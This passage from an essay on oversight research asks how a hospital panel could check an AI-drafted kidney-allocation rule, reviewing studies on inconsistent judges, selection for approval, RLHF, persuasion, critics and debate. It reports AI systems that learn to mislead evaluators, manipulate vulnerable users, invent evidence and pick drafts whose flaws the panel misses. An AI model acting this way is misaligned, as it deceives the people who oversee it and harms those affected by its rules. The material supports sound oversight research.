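| Gains 10 years, no dependants, waited 1 year, works 20 hours, morbidly obese | Gains 10 years, no dependants, waited 7 years, works 30 hours, normal weight | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Gains 25 years, 2 dependants, waited 5 years, works 10 hours, normal weight | Gains 20 years, 1 dependant, waited 7 years, works 30 hours, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% |
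| Gains 10 years, 1 dependant, waited 5 years, works 20 hours, underweight | Gains 20 years, no dependants, waited 3 years, works 40 hours, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% |

On the easy pairs, people agreed with one another and with themselves more than 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, 12–14% of a typical participant's answers went against her own usual choice. After accounting for variation between participants, two random answers from the same person to the same controversial pair would differ about a fifth of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six repeated pairs. In the smaller study, which had 19 participants and simpler descriptions, only 5–10% of people's answers on the pairs meant to be controversial went against their usual choice.

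The learning-theory calculations earlier assumed, for illustration, that the panel's answer flips 15% of the time on every pair. These results suggest that how often the panel errs depends heavily on the pair. On easy pairs, a panel could test a rule almost as if it never made mistakes. But nearly any sensible rule gives the right answer on those pairs, so telling a good rule from a mediocre one mostly requires the pairs on which people waver.

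Boerstler and colleagues found no evidence that participants gave inconsistent answers because they answered too quickly. On the controversial pairs, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one of the pairs. The number of details on which the patients differed did not explain much of the inconsistency either. The best predictor was how close the decision was for that participant. The researchers estimated from all of a participant's choices how much weight she gave each feature, then scored the two patients with those weights. Her answers were less stable when the scores were closer.

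This pattern suggests that people who change their answers may often see the two patients' claims as about equal. If so, the instability matters less than it first appears, because either decision is tolerable for such a pair. Participants were not offered a "no preference" option, which would have helped separate near-ties from real confusion. How a rule decides close calls still matters if it consistently favors one group. If every near-tie between a disabled patient and another patient goes to the other patient, disabled patients have grounds for complaint, even though the bias would not be visible in any single pair.

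Errors on close calls also matter to anyone who builds a rule from people's choices. In a separate part of his study, Wu trained a small model to predict which of two responses people prefer, after reversing 30% of the answers it learned from. Reversing the clearest choices flipped the model's preferences on 23% of pairs, while reversing the closest ones flipped them on 40%. Reversing half of all the answers at random, which leaves nothing to learn, flipped them on 44%. People are most likely to reverse their own choices when those choices are close, according to Boerstler and colleagues.

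Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether a rule inferred from someone's answers on one day would match a rule inferred from her answers on another. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' verdicts on all 5.76 million possible pairs in the larger study. Two simple models from the same participant agreed on 82.7% of pairs on average. Models of two different participants agreed on 77.7%, although each of these used all of a person's sessions, which should make them more accurate. Some of the disagreement between sessions comes from inferring a rule from only 60 answers. To measure this, they simulated a participant who applied one fixed rule perfectly, and models of different sessions agreed on 89.3%. The gap between 89.3% and 82.7% is a rough estimate of how much people's standards shifted between sessions. Such shifts affect drafting as well as checking, because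 a panel that infers a points rule from its verdicts may get a different rule a few days later.

The participants took a median of six or seven seconds over a controversial pair, while the hospital panel would have ten minutes and could discuss it. Longer deliberation may make people steadier, but the experiment can't show whether it does, because nobody took that long. The researchers analysed only people who answered at least half the questions, 52 of the 82 who started the larger study, and those who dropped out might have been less stable. Boerstler and colleagues report that an earlier study of a different kind of dilemma, about whether to sacrifice some lives to save others, found that 8–20% of participants reversed their answers when asked again.

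### Comparing writers with checkers

None of these experiments asked one group to write a specification and another to check one for the same value problem, and then scored both groups by the same standard. Tessler and colleagues come closest, since one member of each group wrote a statement and the others judged it. But they scored the writing by the judges' approval, so the judges could not be wrong by that measure.

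To compare writing and checking directly, researchers need a mistake that writers can make and checkers can miss. One example could be counting waiting time for a kidney from the listing date, if people agree that this is unfair once someone points it out. Researchers could ask half the participants to write a kidney rule, and count how many of the rules contain the mistake. They would give the other half a machine-written rule that contains it, and count how many people approve the rule without objecting. If 40% of the writers made the mistake and 55% of the checkers missed it, checking would have been less reliable than writing on that point, even if it was much quicker. With about 170 people in each half, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 50% and 65%.

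The planted flaws would have to vary, because an omission, such as a rule that never mentions disability, is probably harder to notice than a clause that is plainly unjust. Researchers could only plant flaws they already knew about, so the experiment would not measure how well people catch mistakes that nobody has thought of yet. A third group could write their own notes before reading the machine's page, as suggested earlier for the panel. If this group caught the planted flaw much more often than those who only read the page, the hospital would have a good reason to make its panel write first, even if it never used the panel's notes.

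## What happens when proposals are selected for winning approval

In the experiment proposed above, researchers would choose a flaw and plant it in the kidney rule. An AI system that drafts many rules and submits only those the panel is likely to approve can produce hidden flaws without anyone planting them. Suppose the system has 100 drafts with one flaw each, and the panel would notice 90 of the flaws. If the system can predict the panel's reactions, it will submit one of the other ten. The panel would then catch none of the flaws in the drafts it sees, even though it would catch 90% of the flaws in drafts picked at random.

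The system's motives don't change this. Whether it is trying to deceive the panel, please it, or follow an instruction to write something the panel will accept, the search keeps the drafts that pass. A draft can pass because it is good or because the panel overlooks its flaws.

### The regret button

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, describes selection by an imaginary device with no mind or motive. The device, called the Outcome Pump, resets time until an outcome the user has specified occurs. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, sets it to favour outcomes in which she is as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

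The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, which almost always resets time if the user presses it. Its designers presumably wanted outcomes that users don't regret. But the pump selects for outcomes in which nobody presses the button, and as the man reaches for it, a burning beam falls and crushes him.

A hospital could make the same mistake by choosing whichever kidney allocation rule draws the fewest complaints. Patients who die waiting don't complain, and patients who can't read the letter explaining the decision rarely do. This method would tend to select a rule that puts the losses on these patients, even if nobody at the hospital meant them harm.

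The story may exaggerate the danger of modest wishes. If the man had asked only for his mother to be outside, the pump would probably have returned the most likely way for that to happen, such as a firefighter arriving in time. But he rewarded every extra metre, so an explosion scored higher than a rescue. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky said the essay's point is that the values a superintelligent machine would need to have are complicated, not that such a machine would fail to understand human values. A proposer's understanding alone would not help the panel, because one that understood the members perfectly would be better at predicting what they overlook.

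### Siren worlds

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the idea to people who inspect whole futures. He imagined a tightly controlled, malicious superintelligence that designs possible future worlds for people to inspect and must faithfully build any world they approve. It can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to show. Armstrong argued that it would design a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering. A whole world is far more complicated than any list of things the inspectors might check, so there is plenty of room to hide the suffering where they won't look.

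He then considered the case without a malicious designer. Anyone who searched all possible worlds for the most appealing would still eventually find some siren worlds. Good worlds may be more common, since a siren world needs both suffering and a way to conceal it, but the highest-ranked worlds would still be what he called marketing worlds. These need not hide anything evil, but they are as good as possible at impressing inspectors. Really happy people have bad days and don't keep announcing their happiness, so a world full of puppets that displayed happiness all the time would score higher.

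His argument assumes that the most impressive proposal is not the best one. If the most impressive kidney rule were also the fairest, the panel could search as widely as it liked.

### The best of a thousand proposals

Whether approval reflects quality depends on how the panel's errors are distributed. Suppose a proposal's approval equals its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error of a proposal picked at random averages zero, so its approval is a fair guide to its quality.

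Now suppose the hospital adopts the most approved of 1,000 proposals. The variance of approval is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winner's approval averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes about 2.3 to the winner's approval.

The panel has still gained a lot. Proposals have an average quality of 0, and a perfect judge would have picked one with a quality of about 3.2. With a million proposals, the winner's approval rises to about 6.9 and its quality to about 3.4. A wider search finds a better proposal, but the panel also overrates it by more.

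The outcome is much worse if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are small but a few are enormous. In Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, for example, half the errors lie between −0.8 and 0.8, compared with ±0.7 for the normal distribution, but about one in 800 is greater than 20. Among 1,000 proposals, the largest error is usually above 20, while few if any proposals have a quality much above 3. The winner is therefore usually the proposal with the largest error, and its quality averages only about 0.1, barely better than a random choice. With a million proposals, the average falls below 0.01, so considering more proposals makes the result worse.

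A proposal can reach a very high score by being very good, by having a very large error, or by some of each. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a score of 10 most likely comes from a quality of 5 and an error of 5. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, an error of 10 is much more likely than a quality of 5, so a score of 10 usually means the panel has made a big mistake.

Nobody has measured which case applies when people judge rules. If the panel's errors come from misreading a clause or undervaluing a group, they may be modest. If some arguments or phrases could persuade its members of almost anything, the errors would be heavy-tailed, as Armstrong's siren worlds require.

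### Many attempts at one test

A search can also wear out a fixed test. The earlier figure of about 300 judged pairs, for an error rate of *e* = 1% and a risk of *d* = 5% of being fooled, is for a single rule. If the proposer may try *k* rules against the same pairs and submit any that passes, every try gives a bad rule another chance to slip through. As with learning a rule from a list of *k* candidates, the panel then needs

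m = (1/e)(ln k + ln(1/d))

judgements.

| Rules the proposer may try | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 300 |
| 1,000 | about 990 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | about 7,230 |

If the panel kept to 300 pairs and the proposer tried 1,000 rules, each with an error rate of exactly 1%, about 49 of them would pass. If the proposer can try all 2¹⁰⁰ points rules, the panel has to judge as many pairs to check a proposal as it would to learn the rule from scratch, because the proposer is using the panel's verdicts to find the rule.

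Each doubling of the number of tries adds about 69 pairs. Yudkowsky counted a Last Judge's repeated vetoes in bits, where one bit is one doubling. Allowing three tries, as he would, adds about 110 pairs, and allowing sixteen, which he wouldn't, adds about 277.

This calculation assumes that the proposer learns only whether each rule passed. If the panel also lists the pairs that each rule got wrong, the proposer soon knows the whole test.

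### Models trained on approval

AI companies routinely select for approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training models to win human approval makes their errors harder to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave evaluators three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the work, but it was hardly more accurate. In one version of the story task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

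The evaluators could write their own tests for the programs, which were not used in training. Some of the trained model's wrong programs still passed all of these tests, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Training had rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, and the evaluators tended to write simple tests too. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing.

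Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have known the right answer. The reward model, which predicted the ratings, never saw the story. When they reran one version of the story task with a newer model and the full text, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (guessing would score 50%). They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain a model on the programming task, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

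In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues said that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose because people with little time cannot check a long text either. Their paper should have said so, but the point matters for specifications of values. The rerun suggests that a model learns to give correct answers when it can find them and the training can reward them. The kidney panel is more like the reward model that never saw the story, because the panel cannot look up how much a year of waiting should count.

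*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar effect. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, but empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became more common. The statement "the same formula applies to every patient" would be paltering in a kidney proposal whose formula puts every disabled patient last. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how, after an update in April 2025, GPT-4o replied admiringly to a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

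High overall approval can also hide harm to a small group of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a test on 50 random users would include no vulnerable ones 36% of the time.

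In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models almost entirely for how far they shifted a listener's belief. The models played prosecutors in historical London trials, using a fixed list of evidence, and another AI model played the juror. After 100 training steps, a model facing a stubborn juror invented more than six pieces of evidence per case, up from about one. Honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication.

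When Wei and colleagues later asked the models about the invented claims, the models sometimes accepted them as true, even outside the courtroom role. Some of the fabrication was therefore error rather than deliberate deceit, but it would still have misled a juror. The best safeguard combined guidance on honest strategies, a little training on honest examples and penalties for dishonest ones. The penalties required a judge that could compare each claim with the list of evidence, and no such list exists for claims about fairness.

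### Persuaders that beat expert humans

So far the panel has mostly read a page by itself. A proposer that can also argue for its page is harder to judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human experts try to persuade 6,923 people in text conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

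The human experts included 56 elite debaters, who chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved people another 4.6 points. The AI was still more persuasive after 43 of the debaters had practised against it and studied its replies. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

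The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally, and whether people thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. The kidney panel should therefore limit how much a proposer may write as well as check its facts, although even the limited AI was as persuasive as an elite debater.

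Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A hospital could therefore have its panel vote again after some months without hearing from the proposer. But a fading opinion doesn't prove the argument was bad, because people forget good arguments too.

People do learn to distrust a bad adviser if someone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that always argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.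 The questions were puzzles in subjects such as physics and probability, and people found many of them hard, so the results may overstate how easily people are persuaded on matters they care about. But the hospital could give such feedback only on matters of fact, not on how much waiting should count.

### An honest persuader with mistaken values

These results also raise a worry about an AI system that is honest and means well. It might reach a mistaken view of ethics, believe it, and argue for it so skilfully that people accept it permanently. A lie detector would not help, because the system would not be lying.

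Ordinary training could produce an AI that writes convincing but bad arguments. Suppose developers want an AI to be better at moral philosophy, so they have it write arguments and reward the ones that professional philosophers rate highly. This selects for arguments that convince philosophers, and a bad argument that convinces them earns the same reward as a good one. The developers could instead penalise the AI whenever it convinces people of something provably false. But that works only on questions with provable answers, and the AI might learn to be less convincing on those questions.

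Persuasion can raise the panel's approval while making that approval less informative. Suppose the panel, reading alone, approves 60% of good rules and 20% of bad ones. Its approval triples the odds that a rule is good. If a skilled advocate raises these figures to 90% and 80%, approval multiplies the odds by only 1.125. If the truth were much easier to argue for, the two figures would stay far apart. Jones and colleagues found that the truth was easier to argue for only when people were already very confident in their answers.

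The panel still has reason to hear arguments, since a member who has overlooked late referrals needs someone to tell her about them. The danger is greatest when the same system chooses the rule, the arguments and the order in which the panel hears them.

### Fresh cases and smaller searches

Even if the panel tests each new proposal on fresh cases, a bad rule can get through by luck. With 300 new pairs each time, a proposer that submits 14 different rules, each with a 1% error rate, has about an even chance of getting at least one approved. To keep the total risk of approving such a rule at 5% over ten attempts, the panel needs about 530 new pairs per attempt, or 5,300 in all.

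The panel should also draw the pairs at random from real patients rather than invent them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators wrote tests that the model had never seen, and some of its wrong programs still passed. Random pairs don't have the predictable patterns of tests that people write. However, a proposer that searches for approval will tend to copy the panel's own consistent mistakes, which random pairs don't reveal.

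The panel can also limit the search. Armstrong suggested picking at random among the acceptable worlds, or taking the first acceptable one, instead of looking for the most appealing. Suppose the hospital adopts the first proposal whose approval is above 2. With the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, that proposal's quality averages about 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the most approved of 1,000. With normal errors it averages 1.3, compared with 2.3, so stopping early gives a worse result if the panel's errors are modest. The hospital would have to examine only about 8 proposals in the first case and 13 in the second.

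Armstrong also suggested choosing only among realistic options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give about 33 million possible futures, and he thought a set that small was unlikely to include a marketing world. He required that none of the options be an AI that seeks the inspectors' approval.

That condition is hard to guarantee in the hospital. An AI system can draft a thousand rules, predict the panel's reaction to each, and submit only the one it expects the panel to like most. The panel, unaware of this search, believes it is seeing the first acceptable proposal. So the hospital also has to limit the search inside the system, for example by asking for its first draft, but it may have no way to confirm that it got one.

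Christiano advised Wentworth to reject anything whose merit is not obvious. This helps against some proposals selected for winning approval. A strict rule against unreadable code, for example, would have caught some of the wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' study. But a proposer who knows that the panel rejects unclear proposals can optimise for clarity too, and a marketing world would pass the test because it would look obviously good.

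### Proposers that do not aim at approval

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the remedies above start from the wrong design. If a system's goal is to find plans that a grader rates highly, it can exploit any mistake in the grader. A better grader has fewer mistakes, but the system still has a reason to look for them, and a more capable system will find more.

Turner illustrated this with a mother who wants her child to work hard. She could make the child care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about hard work itself. The first child gains by fooling her, while the second has no reason to, even if his idea of hard work is a bit rough. He thought developers should aim for systems like the second child. Such a system may still evaluate its own plans, but it does not want to find one that tricks its evaluation, just as a doctor who wants a fair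 kidney rule does not look for arguments that would convince her an unfair one is fair.

On this view the hospital should ask a system that cares about fairness for a fair rule and use the panel's vote as a check, rather than ask for the rule the panel is most likely to approve. The vote would then be much better evidence that the rule is fair, because the system's mistakes would no longer concentrate where the panel can't see them.

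Turner's approach would require developers to first give the system roughly the right values, which the written specification was supposed to help them do. The approach may need less than a full specification, since many people care about fairness without being able to define it. But a system that cares about fairness and one that cares about approval could give the panel the same proposal with the same explanation. To tell them apart, the panel would need evidence about how the developers trained the system, and Wen and colleagues' dispute with their critics shows how easily a training procedure can reward something other than what its designers describe.

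## Checking with help from AI critics and debaters

A proposer that searches for rules the panel will approve ends up submitting rules whose flaws the panel overlooks. A second AI system could search for those flaws and show them to the panel. Christiano told Wentworth that confirming a flaw is usually easy once someone has found it, so a panel with a good critic might manage to check a rule that it could not check alone. This works only if the critic can put the flaw into words and the panel can tell a real flaw from an invented one.

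### Critics that point out flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on language models much weaker than today's. They trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who looked alone. Assisted readers also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead.

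Most of the flaws that the assisted readers reported came directly from the model, so a kidney panel with such a critic would mainly decide which criticisms are fair. That decision matters because a model can criticise anything. Saunders and colleagues' model criticised even perfect summaries, and a separate score estimated whether a summary had any flaws.

They also compared how well models could detect a flawed answer with how well they could state the flaw. They found no clear sign that this gap closed as models grew, which suggests that even large models have information about an answer that they leave out of their critiques. A critic might rate the kidney page as probably flawed but criticize only its punctuation. The panel could also ask for the rating and look harder at pages with a bad one, but it can't check a rating alone the way it can check a stated fault.

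Finding more flaws may not lead to better verdicts either. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described a critic that his team at OpenAI had trained on programs with bugs that people had inserted. It missed far fewer bugs than ChatGPT did on similar programs. The team then asked people to judge whether model-written programs were correct without running them. They did better on average with the critic's help, but chance could explain the difference.

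### Letting the proposer answer back

A critic that gets the last word can win with a misleading objection. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving both sides a turn. Two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. Developers would train them by having them debate each other many times, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test by experiment.

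In an invented debate about the kidney rule, a hospital asks whether to adopt the page, which gives 1.75 points for each year of life that a transplant would add and 1 point for each year waited. The proposer says yes, but the critic says no and describes two patients who would each gain ten years. Ms Adams started dialysis six years ago, but her doctor put her on the transplant list only last year. Mr Brown started dialysis three years ago and joined the list immediately. The page counts waiting time from the listing date, so Mr Brown gets the kidney with 20.5 points to Ms Adams's 18.5.

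The panel is inclined to reject the page. The proposer then replies that many patients began dialysis at other hospitals, so nobody can verify their starting dates, whereas the listing dates are reliable. The panel finds this reasonable and leans towards accepting the page again. The critic answers that a national register records every patient's first dialysis session, and shows the panel Ms Adams's entry. The proposer concedes.

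A panel that had voted after the proposer's reply would have approved the page. Irving and colleagues therefore end a debate when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure earlier. The panel itself had to judge only whether the entry showed the date and whether a patient should lose a kidney because her doctor was slow.

Neither side mentioned disability, and the panel heard only one of many possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best first move depends on an enormous number of possible games. A novice can't judge two experts' moves but can count the score at the end, and one game between strong players is good evidence about their opening moves. Likewise, a strong critic's choice of objection suggests that it had no better one. A proposer trained on many such debates would learn to open with a page that counts from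 the first dialysis session, because the other page would probably lose.

### What debate could decide with an ideal judge

Irving and colleagues explain the power of debate by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm H and assuming that both debaters play perfectly. The class of questions that H can settle then grows with the number of statements:

- With no statements, the judge computes the answer to a question q directly as H(q). This covers the class P.
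- With one statement, the answer is "yes" if there is some x for which H(q, x) is true. This is the class NP, and x is the certificate.
- With two statements, the answer is "yes" if there is some x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every reply y.

Finding a good kidney rule has the same form as the two-statement debate, with x as the rule, y as a pair of patients and H as the panel's verdict on that pair. If the proposer names a rule and a perfect critic names the worst pair for it, the panel only has to judge that pair. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, including the utilitarian test for action plans. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved it.

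Longer debates can settle claims about quantities. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, and the same method works for counting the rule's errors. Suppose the proposer claims that the panel would reject exactly two million of the rule's 550 billion verdicts. The proposer splits the pairs into two halves and says how many bad verdicts each contains. If the total is false, at least one half must have a false count, and the critic points to one. The proposer splits that half again, and after 39 rounds they disagree about a single pair, which the panel judges. The panel also checks at each round that the two counts add up. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that any problem an efficient debate can decide can be decided with a number of queries to the judge that grows only as the logarithm of the problem's size.

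All of this assumes that the judge answers the last small question correctly. The panel's mistakes would matter less if that question were picked at random, but the debaters choose it. Even if a rule is right on every pair and the panel's ten-minute verdict is wrong on only one pair in a million, a dishonest critic could defeat the rule with any of 550,000 pairs. An honest proposer would then have to convince the panel that it was mistaken, which might take another debate. The panel therefore needs to be reliable on whichever pairs a skilled opponent picks, which is much harder than being reliable on average.

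### Whether value disputes end in a question the panel can answer

The debate about Ms Adams ended well for the panel because it was settled by an entry in a register and a moral judgement that nearly everyone shares. Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a debate needs some facts that the judge can check. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has not, arguing won't help the judge decide whether it was heads. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge and showed it only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters competed to convince it, but the debaters could reveal only real pixels.

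Suppose the critic instead objects that the page puts a disabled patient behind another who has waited equally long, because she will gain four years of life from the transplant and he will gain twelve. The proposer replies that the page counts years, not disability, and would treat anyone with the same life expectancy the same way. The critic raises the patients' group's comparison with poor people, who also tend to die younger. The proposer answers that a kidney does more good if it gives someone twelve more years than if it gives someone four. The panel can check every fact in this exchange and still not know who won, because they still have to decide how much the extra eight years should count against the unfairness to her, which the page was supposed to settle.

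Irving and colleagues allow a debater to argue that a question is too hard to answer. In their example, two debaters disagree over whether someone should holiday in Alaska or Bali, and one could say that the places are too different to compare. The other then has to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. On the kidney page, a debater could similarly argue that rates of 1.5 and 2 points per year gained are equally defensible. If the other debater can't refute this, the panel has learned that it may choose either rate. But the debates are useless if debaters can always win by claiming that nobody can know the answer.

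A debate also follows a single line of argument, but a verdict on a rule may depend on many considerations at once. Irving and colleagues suggest that one side could summarise how the considerations balance out, and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They note that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. A page of points adds considerations together, but the panel may not judge fairness that way.

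Irving and Askell want AI systems to aim at a form of idealised endorsement, but they expect some moral disagreements to remain even then. They also suspect that debate amplifies whatever ability the judge already has. A biased judge who is willing to change her mind may end up unbiased, because an honest debater will point out the bias, but a judge who likes hearing her prejudices confirmed will reward debaters for confirming them, and training will reinforce that behaviour. If so, debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knows whether most people are above it. Irving and colleagues likewise thought that someone could easily believe debate would work for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it would work for complex moral questions.

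Researchers can still test part of this without knowing the right answers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out about 5,000 job applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. The name changed how often employers replied. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could therefore measure whether a debate makes judges less sensitive to it. The kidney panel could do the same with its earlier consistency test, which changes the order of the patients on the form.

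### Wrong arguments with no findable mistake

Debate can also fail on factual questions when a false argument is long enough. Suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. The critic knows it isn't, because fast tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. The debater says the lower part of the possible range contains no factor and neither does the upper part. One of those claims is false, but the critic can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are, and nobody has a fast way to find out. If the debater splits the range into 1,024 parts, the critic has one chance in 1,024 of pointing to the false claim.

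In this example the critic could explain the test to the judge, but most subjects offer no such shortcut. Elizabeth Barnes and others ran debates between people about physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and credit it to work Barnes published in 2020.

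The kidney proposer could claim that its page will shorten the average wait and support this with 1,000 small steps about referrals, refusals and failed transplants. The critic doubts the conclusion because it has seen similar rules lengthen waits at other hospitals, but every step looks plausible. If one step is wrong and the panel can check only ten, it has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. The other 99% of the time, the argument would look the same to the panel as an honest one, because every step it checked would be correct.

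The honest debater can avoid this by writing out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that an honest debater with limited computing power can then win. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, the version that people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

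Brown-Cohen and colleagues' alternative gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims. The estimator says how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then challenge one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. In the kidney example, the critic could give each of the proposer's 1,000 steps a probability slightly below 100%, and the proposer would have to show that one of those figures was clearly unreasonable.

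However, the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99% chance, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the prover can't show that 99% is badly wrong for any step. If the conclusion needs any 60 out of 100 independent pieces of evidence to hold, it remains almost certain even when each has only a 90% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes in these probabilities do not change the conclusion much. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument wins, and that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation. Three of the researchers later found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

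The protocol errs towards rejection, which for the hospital means keeping last year's rule. Still, Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it right to be suspicious of an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. One example would be an argument that the page is fair because it passes 100 separate moral tests, all of them close calls. An argument that it passes most of many independent tests would be more robust, and the panel could accept it without settling every test.

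### Debates judged by people

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results, and two recent ones tested it on people who began with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and the judges could question both. In a comparison called consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. This resembles a proposer defending its specification unopposed.

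Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about seven points from debate. Rahman and colleagues report a larger advantage for mainstream judges, 15.2 points, because they compare debate with consultancy, which made those judges less accurate. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a lone consultant argued against it. Much of the benefit of having an opponent was therefore that it kept judges from being persuaded to give up correct answers.

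The second experiment covered subjects that few people know about, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. In the main comparison, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a lone consultant did not. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Even after a debate, single judges were wrong 42% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

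Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helped people answer a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Such transfer matters for a specification because the panel can debate only a few cases and must judge from them how the rule will treat the rest.

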